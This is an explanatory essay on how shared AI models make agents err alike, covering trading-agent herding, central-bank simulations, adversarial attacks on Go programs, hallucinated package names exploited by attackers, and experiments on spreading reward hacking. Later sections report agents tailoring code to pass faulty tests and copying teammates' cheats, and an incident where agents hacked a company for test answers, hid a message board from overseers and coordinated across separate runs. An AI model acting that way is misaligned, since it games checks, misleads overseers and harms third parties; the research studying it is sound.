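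Traders can also sell together without a common formula. In August 2007, quantitative hedge funds, which trade on statistical signals, held similar positions and unloaded them at the same time. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) blame similar trading algorithms for the flash crash of May 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Language models played no part in either episode, but Ross and colleagues ask whether they could cause new ones, and whether better models make this more likely.

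### Whether better models err more alike

Ross and colleagues split each trader's action into two parts. Suppose a share trades at $100 but is worth $120. A trader who buys because of the $20 gap helps to move the price toward the true value, and they call this part of the action corrective. The rest, the residual, is the trader's response to anything else, such as recent trends, news or a shortage of cash. In symbols,

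*a* = λ*G* + *r*

where *a* is the amount the trader buys (negative for a sale), *G* is the gap between the true value and the price, and *r* is the residual. The researchers choose λ by fitting a straight line to the trader's actions, so *r* averages zero and is uncorrelated with the gap. If traders' residuals are correlated, their average has a variance floor.

Residuals can be correlated because traders run the same model or because they are in the same situation. Suppose the model contributes a variance of 1, the common situation another 1, and each trader's own randomness 2. The residuals of two copies then have a correlation of (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5. Two traders that run unrelated models share only the situation, so the correlation between their residuals is 1/4, or 0.25. Mixing models can lower the average correlation toward 0.25, but not below it.

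*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an experiment with AI agents in a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for different models. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent on its own, even though a market is supposed to pool what its traders know.

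Ross and colleagues measured residuals directly by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, volatility (how much the price had been moving) and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per scenario, fitted the line for each model and calculated the correlation between residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability had more strongly correlated residuals. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

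The variance of one model's residual was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' residuals, so averaging even a very large group would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent models.

The reported p-values of 0.001 and below overstate the evidence that correlation rises with ability, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could shift six of the 21 points. The finding about companies is based on even less data. The researchers list eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, but in their comparison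 a shared company mattered too.

A residual is also not necessarily an error. The fitted line removes a model's response to the gap but not its response to volatility or analysts' opinions. If two models trade cautiously when volatility is high, their residuals will be correlated, even though caution may be wise. A weak model that responds erratically to the same information will have residuals unlike those of other models. The correlation may therefore rise with ability partly because more able models interpret the scenarios more competently. Ross and colleagues accept that residuals can include well-reasoned responses.

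### Good and bad information in a simulated market

Whether similarity among traders causes harm depends on what they have in common. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single stock, whose true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Copies of one model traded alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Each copy saw a rough estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales.

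For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as copies replaced more of the noise traders. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the smallest gap because it placed the largest orders in response to a gap of a given size.

In a second experiment, every copy also read eight comments about the market each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, every order the copies placed moved the price toward the true value. When the comments all said the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and advised trading on a lower one, the pricing error rose steeply as copies made up more of the market. With copies alone, the error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. The share of orders that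 moved the price toward the true value fell to 68 percent for Gemini copies, 54 percent for Haiku copies and 42 percent for Sonnet copies.

The comments were very strong misinformation because they amounted to an instruction and reached every copy in every round. The market also had no better-informed traders. In a real market, someone who knew the share was worth 120 could buy it cheaply from the copies, which would help bring the price back up. The simulation therefore shows how far copies can push a price when nobody trades against them.

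Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, had the largest errors in the first experiment and the fewest correct orders in the second. Each market contained copies of only one model, so similarity between different models cannot explain this, and the results do not show that better models are riskier because they are more alike. Sonnet traded more cautiously in the first experiment, and in the second it may have followed the commentary more closely.

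### Shared opinions and automatic selling

Kohli also finds that AI investors are very alike but attributes market-wide losses to something else. In this simulation, each client of a wealth management service has an agent that forms views on 20 shares, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents follow formulas, and Kohli chose the correlation between their views to match measurements of real language models. Part of each view is common to all models, part is specific to the company that provides the model, and part is specific to the client. The average correlation between two clients' views is

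ρ = (1 − *h*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)*H*]

Here *h* is the share of the variance specific to clients, *c* is the share of the remainder common to all models, and *H* is the probability that two random clients use the same provider. With *h* at 0.4, *c* at 0.48 and *H* at 0.66, ρ is 0.49, so millions of clients are equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors. Even if hardly any two clients used the same provider, the millions of clients would be equivalent to only about 3.5 independent investors.

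Kohli took *c* from Ross and colleagues' experiment, so his result does not independently confirm their similar figure. *H* comes from consumer chatbot use, where one provider had 80.5 percent of the market in September 2026. The providers' shares of invested money may be quite different.

To measure how much agents endanger the market, Kohli calculated how far their trading pushes it down in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. When agents held 5 percent of the market, this fall was at least 1.4 percent. Moving clients from one dominant provider to ten equal ones barely changed it (by 0.2 percent of its size, give or take 5 percent). When agents held their views more strongly, the fall was 1.4 percent if they all used one provider and 2.1 percent if their views were independent, so sharing a provider appeared to reduce the fall slightly.

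In Kohli's simulation, losses came instead from automatic selling. Half of the agents reduce a client's holdings when volatility rises above a target, and three in ten halve the holdings when the client's losses exceed 15 percent. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves, and the agents trade immediately. The agents caused losses 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed clients once a month, on different days for different clients. The losses fell by 63 percent when Kohli varied the thresholds for selling, spread trades over five days and capped the agents' total trading in a crisis.

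Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding a tenth of the market. The agents would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. But in 2008 they would have made the market's low slightly higher, because they would have sold early in the long decline and started buying again before it ended.

The different conclusions about similar models mostly reflect what each simulation leaves out. Ross and colleagues' market has only one share, so a mistaken view of that share affects the whole market. In Kohli's market of 20 shares, an agent that likes one share usually sells others to buy it, so the average price hardly moves even if every client does this. Kohli argues that similar models still make investors crowd into the same individual shares, but the simulation gives this little support, because switching to ten equal providers did not measurably reduce the distortion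 of individual prices.

Kohli also separates the automatic selling from the models. Clients of every provider have the same selling rules and volatility estimate, so changing the provider cannot make their sales less alike. Ross and colleagues' traders have no such rules, and the language model decides every trade. In practice, a firm might let its model decide when to sell in a crisis or write the firm's selling rules. Copies of the model might then all choose the same threshold, so relying on one model could itself synchronize the sales. Kohli's result applies to firms that set these rules independently of the model.

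The results also depend on how much an order is assumed to move the price. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, doubling the imbalance between purchases and sales moves the price twice as far. Kohli uses a square-root rule that fits real trading data better, under which doubling the imbalance moves the price only about 1.4 times as far. This keeps one round of selling from growing without limit, and largely explains why the losses Kohli finds rise slowly with agents' share of the market, from 0.6 percent when agents hold 1 percent of it to 2.2 percent when they hold 15 percent.

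When Kohli made price moves proportional to orders and gave every agent selling rules, losses rose from 3.1 to 10.5 percent as the agents' share grew from 5 to 20 percent. With proportional price moves, the slight advantage of similar models also shrank to a level that chance could explain, though similar models still did not increase losses. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) summarizes a model by Meng and Chen in which risk grows more than proportionally with the use of AI. This may be partly because prices usually respond proportionally to orders in the family of models to which theirs belongs.

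The simulations' findings on false information are more consistent. Kohli gave some or all agents a false pessimistic signal for five days and measured how far the market fell as a result.

| Agents that receive the false signal | Largest fall caused |
|---|---|
| All, with one dominant provider | 1.22% |
| All, with ten equal providers | 1.28% |
| Only those of a provider with 80 percent of clients | 1.05% |
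| Only those of a provider with 40 percent of clients | 0.67% |
| Only those of one of ten equal providers | 0.19% |

The damage from a fault in one provider's model depends on how many clients use it, but the number of providers makes almost no difference if the fault is in an input that reaches every model. The false comments in Ross and colleagues' paper were also a shared input, so by their account of residuals, a mixture of models would have had much the same problem.

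### Evidence from real trading

Agents running one model have already traded with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day tournament in which people funded 3,505 agents to trade 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet trends. All the agents ran Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but their users could write instructions and adjust settings such as appetite for risk.

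On March 1, 45 percent of the active agents (1,544) bought the same coin, FEET, within one hour. Over the whole tournament, the agents averaged roughly 600 transactions an hour across all coins, or about 300,000 in total, so this buying was far outside their normal behavior.

Other figures from the tournament are weaker evidence. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. But the agents averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes. If half were sales, there would be about 50 sales, or four for each of the 12 coins, so ten sales would not be very unusual even for one coin. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios also rose from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 means that both hold exactly the same coins. However, the organizers periodically removed the weakest coin, and having fewer coins to choose from makes portfolios more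 alike even if agents choose at random.

The tournament had no comparison group of people or of agents running other models, so it cannot show how much of the rush for FEET came from the shared weights. The agents also watched the same prices, and their users may have read the same news. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper on the tournament, describes its herding results as observational and limited to one market and one family of models.

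A later group of agents provides better evidence about a shared input. Most ran another Qwen model, and most traded with pretend money at real prices. The software showed each agent the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded contracts. Agents chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not on the list, although the two had similar market conditions. The number of contracts the software listed therefore influenced what all the agents bought.

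Agents running different companies' models can also favor the same trades. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a recommendation on the same stock, they all recommended buying it 97 percent of the time in calm markets and 96 percent after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. A majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 64.9 percent for independent advisers of the same accuracy.

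The correlation is so high mainly because the models almost always gave the same answer. Three advisers who always say "buy" will be wrong on the same occasions, even if their reasons differ. Zhang also counted only the cases in which every model recommended either buying or selling. Of all DeepSeek's recommendations, 27.5 percent were to sell, so most of these must have come on days when at least one of the other models had no recommendation. The models disagreed more than the comparison suggests, often because one of them advised no trade.

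Shared optimism would also affect a falling market differently from portfolio insurance, because investors who followed these models after a fall would mostly have bought, which supports prices. The danger would be that they keep buying overpriced shares, or that a later event makes all the models' forecasts pessimistic at once.

Which models trade can matter as much as how many firms use each one. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) describes a simulated market with 15 agents, five each running small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The agents received news of layoffs at a company, either as bare facts or with an explanation added. The explanation raised the share of Mistral agents that traded from 14 to 75 percent, and their share of all orders from 18 to 57 percent. Across 30 pairs of matched runs, the 15 agents together went from 54 more sales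 than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

The market had the same three models throughout, so a regulator who counted models would have seen no change. In a larger test with six new announcements, adding one favorable and one unfavorable opinion to the same facts shifted an average of 21 percent of trades from one model to another. Different wording shifted 14 percent, and different models gained in half of the cases. The wording of news therefore affects how varied the orders are, but which model will dominate is hard to predict. The models were small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

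There is also early evidence about people who take advice from a chatbot. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, finds that individual investors' trades are more synchronized when ChatGPT is available. These investors have their own money and plans, and the shared model affects the market only through what they ask it and whether they follow its answers.

According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers found that language models were less inclined than people to follow other traders and relied mostly on their own information. This is evidence against contagion, but agents could still behave alike because they share a model. Models may also imitate in other situations, since in another experiment covered by the survey they copied analysts' ratings included in the prompt. According to the survey, none of the studies it reviewed had applied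 standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

### What central banks are testing

Central banks are concerned about both shared models and common triggers. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed them in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on June 30, 2026. She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". Regulators therefore have to consider whether they can observe and contain the agents' combined behavior, as well as whether each firm uses its model properly.

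Breeden raised several possible responses. Regulators could check that markets are resilient enough to cope with AI agents, or explore building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. They might also need a way to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models cause a crash. Many stock markets already have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall. Kohli considers these necessary but says they act late. In the simulation, trading limits that took effect earlier, together with more varied selling rules, prevented much of the loss.

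In a letter published in April 2026, the Bank of England rejected the parliamentary Treasury Committee's description of its approach to AI as "wait-and-see". It said it was running scenario analysis and simulations, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank already had experience with stress tests in which financial firms respond over several rounds as they learn what others have done.

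Some theorists doubt that monitoring can be enough. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove, under their assumptions, that when a shared model has a fault, the expected loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain minimum, however many agents there are. They also assume that some harmful actions are irreversible and that no review can stop them in time, so only prevention helps. They recommend limiting reliance on any single model in advance. Both work in the Federal Reserve system but write only for themselves, and their numbers are illustrative. Kohli's results suggest that such a limit would contain a fault in one provider's model but do little about synchronized selling.

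The Bank of England's new simulations are part of a joint project, still under way in June 2026, with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The comparison could help settle the disagreement between Ross and colleagues' work and Kohli's by showing whether language models start selling together in a crisis without having been given a rule to do so.

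## How outsiders exploit sameness and how errors spread between copies

In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, false commentary pushed every copy in the same wrong direction. Someone could deliberately supply such commentary for profit if it earned more than it cost to find out what misleads the model.

### The cost of finding a weakness

Let F be the cost of finding a weakness and *g* the gain from using it on one copy. If the weakness works on N copies, the search pays when

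N*g* > F

Suppose North, the box supplier, can spend $20,000 testing quotes on a rented copy until it finds a quote that makes the model overpay by $50. North profits if the quote works on more than 400 firms. If a thousand firms use copies of the model, the quote would bring in $50,000. If those firms were instead split evenly among ten unrelated models, North would need a different quote for each model. Each quote would cost $20,000 to find and bring in $5,000, so North wouldn't bother.

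The firms also gain from sameness, because one fix protects every copy. Suppose North's trick earns $10 a day from each firm, and each firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of noticing it and telling the developer. The chance that at least one of N firms does so on a given day is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

| Firms | Average days until someone notices | North's gain if the fix is immediate | North's gain if the fix takes 30 days |
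|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| 100 | 10.5 | $10,500 | $40,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | $16,000 | $316,000 |

If the fix is immediate, North gains less than 60 percent more from a thousand firms than from ten, because the larger group discovers the trick sooner. North would not recover its $20,000 at any size in the table. If the fix is delayed by 30 days, North gains 24 times as much from the thousand firms as from the ten.

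The table assumes that firms notice the trick independently. If they all check invoices with copies of the same model, a trick that fools one copy may fool them all, and adding firms will do little to speed up discovery.

### The argument over Windows

Computer security experts debated the same trade-off two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that nearly all computers had the same flaws because they ran Microsoft's software. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread quickly because the next computer was likely to run the same software. A spare computer helps if the first one breaks down by chance, but not if the same attack works on both. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to reduce society's dependence on a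 single operating system. The trade association that published their report had spoken against Microsoft during its antitrust case, but said the seven experts reached their conclusions independently.

Two years later, Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, calculated how small a risk per computer could endanger a whole firm. If each of *y* computers catches an infection with probability *x*, and one infected computer infects all the others, the firm's risk is

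1 − (1 − *x*)ʸ

For a firm with 5,000 computers, this probability reaches one half when *x* is about 1 in 7,200. The same formula gives the chance that someone notices North's trick, so a larger group is more likely to include both a first victim and someone who raises the alarm.

Geer and Aucsmith (2003) debated in *Monoculture* whether diversity was worth its price. Aucsmith pointed out that airlines fly few types of aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though one design fault could ground a whole fleet. Firms that use several systems also have to build their own applications for each one.

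Schneier, one of the seven experts, later had doubts as well. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, and that computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. He also argued that one system secured by experts can be safer than two maintained by less expert staff, and that two systems add little diversity anyway. A mixed network may even be less safe, because an attacker can enter through its weakest part. That last point matters less for the box buyers, because their agents are not connected to one another and a trick that works on one model harms only the firms that use that model.

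The US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008), a report on a workshop of experts, separates attacks on badly configured computers from attacks on flaws in the software itself. A single configuration helps against configuration attacks, because experts can set it up carefully, but it makes attacks on software flaws more damaging. The workshop participants believed that configuration attacks were more common at the time. They supported the plan as long as the Air Force also added some automatic variation to the software.

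For AI agents, the configuration is each firm's prompts, permissions and tools, and a flaw in the weights is like a flaw in the software. A firm that caps its agent's payments at last month's price is safe from North's trick even if the trick works on the model. But a flaw in the weights may be much harder to fix than a software bug, as researchers found with programs that play the board game Go.

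### A program that mastered its own copies

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, became far better than any human player by training against copies of itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it.

This attacker could not see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. KataGo plans its moves as if its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so KataGo's predictability helped an outsider who had access to a copy.

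Training the first attacker took only 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead, by getting it to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. The table shows how often the second attacker beat KataGo without the added rule.

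| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

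The attacker rarely beat other programs without further training. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But the weakness was more widespread than these win rates indicate. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, learned its strategy and beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. He also won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. Other people used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These programs have different weights from KataGo, so they are not copies of it, but they probably learned in similar ways.

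KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. After more training, the attacker won 47 percent of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense after more training and tried two others. They trained new attackers against each defended program, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

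| Defense | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|
| More training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training the attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A transformer, the type of network behind language models, in place of KataGo's | 78% |

The defenses made attacks take more compute. The program needed little compute to learn to resist one fixed attack, but a slightly different ring of stones could fool it again. People find the variations about equally easy to handle.

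The transformer had the same weakness, so KataGo's original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think that self-play probably was. A program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore strategies that the copies never use. If no copy tries to capture a large ring, none will learn to protect one. In theory, ideal self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not reach one. The researchers did not train a strong program without self-play for comparison, so they have not proved that self-play was the cause.

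KataGo's mistake resembles the false beliefs in Meulemans and colleagues' theory, which last because no copy does anything that would expose them. KataGo played very well against copies of itself but was still easy for an outsider to exploit. A language model may be less likely to develop this kind of blind spot because it learns largely from text by many different people. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

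### Mistakes an outsider can anticipate

Language models also make repeatable mistakes, including when they write software. Programmers often use packages, ready-made code that they install by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker publishes harmful code under one of those names, anyone who follows the model's advice will install it.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. Invented names are of little use to an attacker unless they recur, as many of these did. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), the researchers took 500 prompts that had led to invented names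 and ran each one ten more times, and 43 percent of the names came back in all ten runs. For those names, one copy's answer was a very good predictor of other copies' answers to the same request.

Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models from four companies the questions Spracklen and colleagues had used. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages the models named did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024.

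The five models invented 2,282 different names between them, and all five invented 104 of these. Those 104 names were less than 5 percent of the total but accounted for 42 percent of the times a model named a nonexistent package. A firm that changes models may therefore keep getting some of the same bad advice, and an attacker can reach users of several companies' models with one name.

Churilov estimates that a survey of this size costs about $1,160, which can serve as F in the cost argument. An attacker who gained a dollar per installation would break even after 1,160 installations. Yet people registered only 25 of the 2,282 names, about 1 percent, in roughly six months. Some may have been researchers reserving names so that attackers couldn't use them, but at least one of the new packages contained malware.

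A registry can protect all its users by blocking a name, without any change to the models. When Churilov sent an earlier list of more than 100 invented names to the main registry for the Python programming language, it replied that only 41 of them could be registered under its existing rules. But blocking a name does not stop the models from recommending it. They still recommended at least 23 names that had once carried malware, which the registries had since removed.

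Purchasing agents also have habits that outsiders could learn. A carrier in Ezaki and colleagues' freight market could test its offers on a rented copy of the model to find out what makes a carrier the early favorite. Anyone who could influence the list of top gainers that the trading software showed its agents might affect what they all bought. Neither study tested whether an outsider could profit this way.

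### Cheating that spreads through a team

The flaws in KataGo and the invented package names were in every copy from the start. Agents that work together can also pick up bad behavior from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, setting out the methods and predictions in advance. About four in five agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

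Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

When Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The system labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

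Some of this gap could arise because every copy is prone to cheat on certain problems. Vaid therefore also wrote the records himself to vary the number of accepted cheats that agents saw. The table shows how many agents then cheated.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
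| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Luna's rate was high even with no cheats in the record, probably because the instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the tests. In another experiment, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read this sentence and in 4 of 68 when they didn't.

By contrast, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, it never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

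Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, a Luna agent reviewed each submission before the next agent saw it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. So Luna could recognize a cheat when reviewing code but often used the same cheat when solving the problem. Agents copied the same code more often when it was labeled as accepted than when it wasn't, so they seem to treat the label as permission. But agents can also learn how to pass the test from rejected cheats, which may be why many copied those too.

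Warnings worked much better before the system accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82 percent when the record labeled the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed every agent the unlabeled code of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share at that point was 12 percent. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

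In a simple model of infection, a modest change in behavior can determine whether cheating spreads. If *k* agents see an act of cheating and each copies it with probability *s*, that act leads to *ks* more on average. When *k* is six, cheating grows at first if *s* is above one-sixth and dies out if it is below.

### How contagion differs from a shared flaw

A developer can find a shared flaw by testing one copy, because each copy has it whether or not the others are present. Contagion may not show up in such a test. A developer who tested Luna alone would have seen it cheat 7 percent of the time, and might not have guessed that it would cheat almost every time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

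Contagion can also end with the session because it spreads through an agent's context, whereas a flaw in the weights recurs in every session. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. The rate was 32 percent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if its record had been empty.

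The shared weights still matter because they affect how readily agents imitate each other. Most Luna agents copied an accepted cheat and no Opus 5.5 agent did, so a team of copies may be almost entirely susceptible or almost entirely resistant. A first cheat is also likely in a large Luna team. At Luna's 7 percent rate, the chance that at least one of 16 agents cheats is 69 percent if they cheat independently, and lower if they tend to cheat on the same problems.

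Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Agents may be less likely to imitate bad behavior in work without such an obvious shortcut.

### Agents that attacked a company

Imitation also seems to have played a part in a real attack. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. The agents set up a hidden message board, shared techniques and began to call themselves a swarm. One agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

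The incident is weaker evidence of contagion than Vaid's experiments, because nobody knows what the same agents would have done without the messages. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may have encouraged agents that were already misbehaving, and they supplied techniques that some agents may have needed to succeed. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the agents' behavior may not be typical of ordinary use.

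Anderson also reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with copies in other runs of a UK government test. In both incidents, the agents communicated in settings meant to keep them independent.

Bad behavior can also spread through something that many agents read, such as a company's code or a popular website. Anderson warns that one misleading feature there could affect all of them at once. Cutting off the agents' messages to one another would not prevent this, because each agent reads the shared source directly.

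## Whether mixing models or adding randomness restores independence

Cutting off messages between agents can stop errors from spreading, but it does not remove errors that the agents already share. One agent can catch another's mistakes only if the two fail on different cases.

### When independence is worth lost accuracy

Suppose two agents check every invoice, and the firm pays a false one only if both miss it. If each agent misses a share *e* of false invoices and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss one with probability

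*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*)

The table shows the result when the first checker misses 5 percent. The rows with a weaker second checker use Gorbett and colleagues' formula for unequal error rates.

| Second checker's error rate | Correlation with the first | False invoices that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 3.1% |

An independent checker that makes twice as many errors therefore lets through about a sixth as many false invoices as a more accurate checker with a correlation of 0.6. It keeps some advantage until its own correlation with the first checker reaches about 0.4. In general, an independent checker with error rate *f* is better than a correlated one with error rate *e* if

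*f* < *e* + ρ(1 − *e*)

The right-hand side is 0.62, because the correlated checker misses 62 percent of the false invoices that get past the first one. But this comparison leaves out false alarms. A useless program that flags 40 percent of all invoices at random would also pass the test. The trade is worthwhile only if the independent checker does not flag too many good invoices.

Different models are far from independent. If the correlations from the Fermi-problem experiment also held for invoices, two copies of one model would both miss 4.6 percent of false invoices, and two different models would both miss 3.1 percent. Replacing one copy with a different model would therefore remove about a third of the joint misses, while full independence would remove about 95 percent.

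Accuracy matters more when the agents vote. *RAL2M* (2026) warns that several weaker, highly correlated models can outvote a strong one. Suppose a strong model is wrong 5 percent of the time and two weaker ones 20 percent. If the weaker models always err together, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time. Even if all three err independently, the majority is wrong 5.6 percent of the time, so the firm would do better with the strong model alone. A weak but independent model is more useful if it can send cases for review than if it gets an equal vote.

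### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers have long tried to get independence by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

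Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

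About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and each shared fault that the researchers had examined appeared in programs from both universities. In one case, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people who never meet make the same mistakes there.

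Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed too casual a process. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), Avizienis describes a stricter method, with rules that isolate the teams and requirements meant to make their work differ. The critics also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

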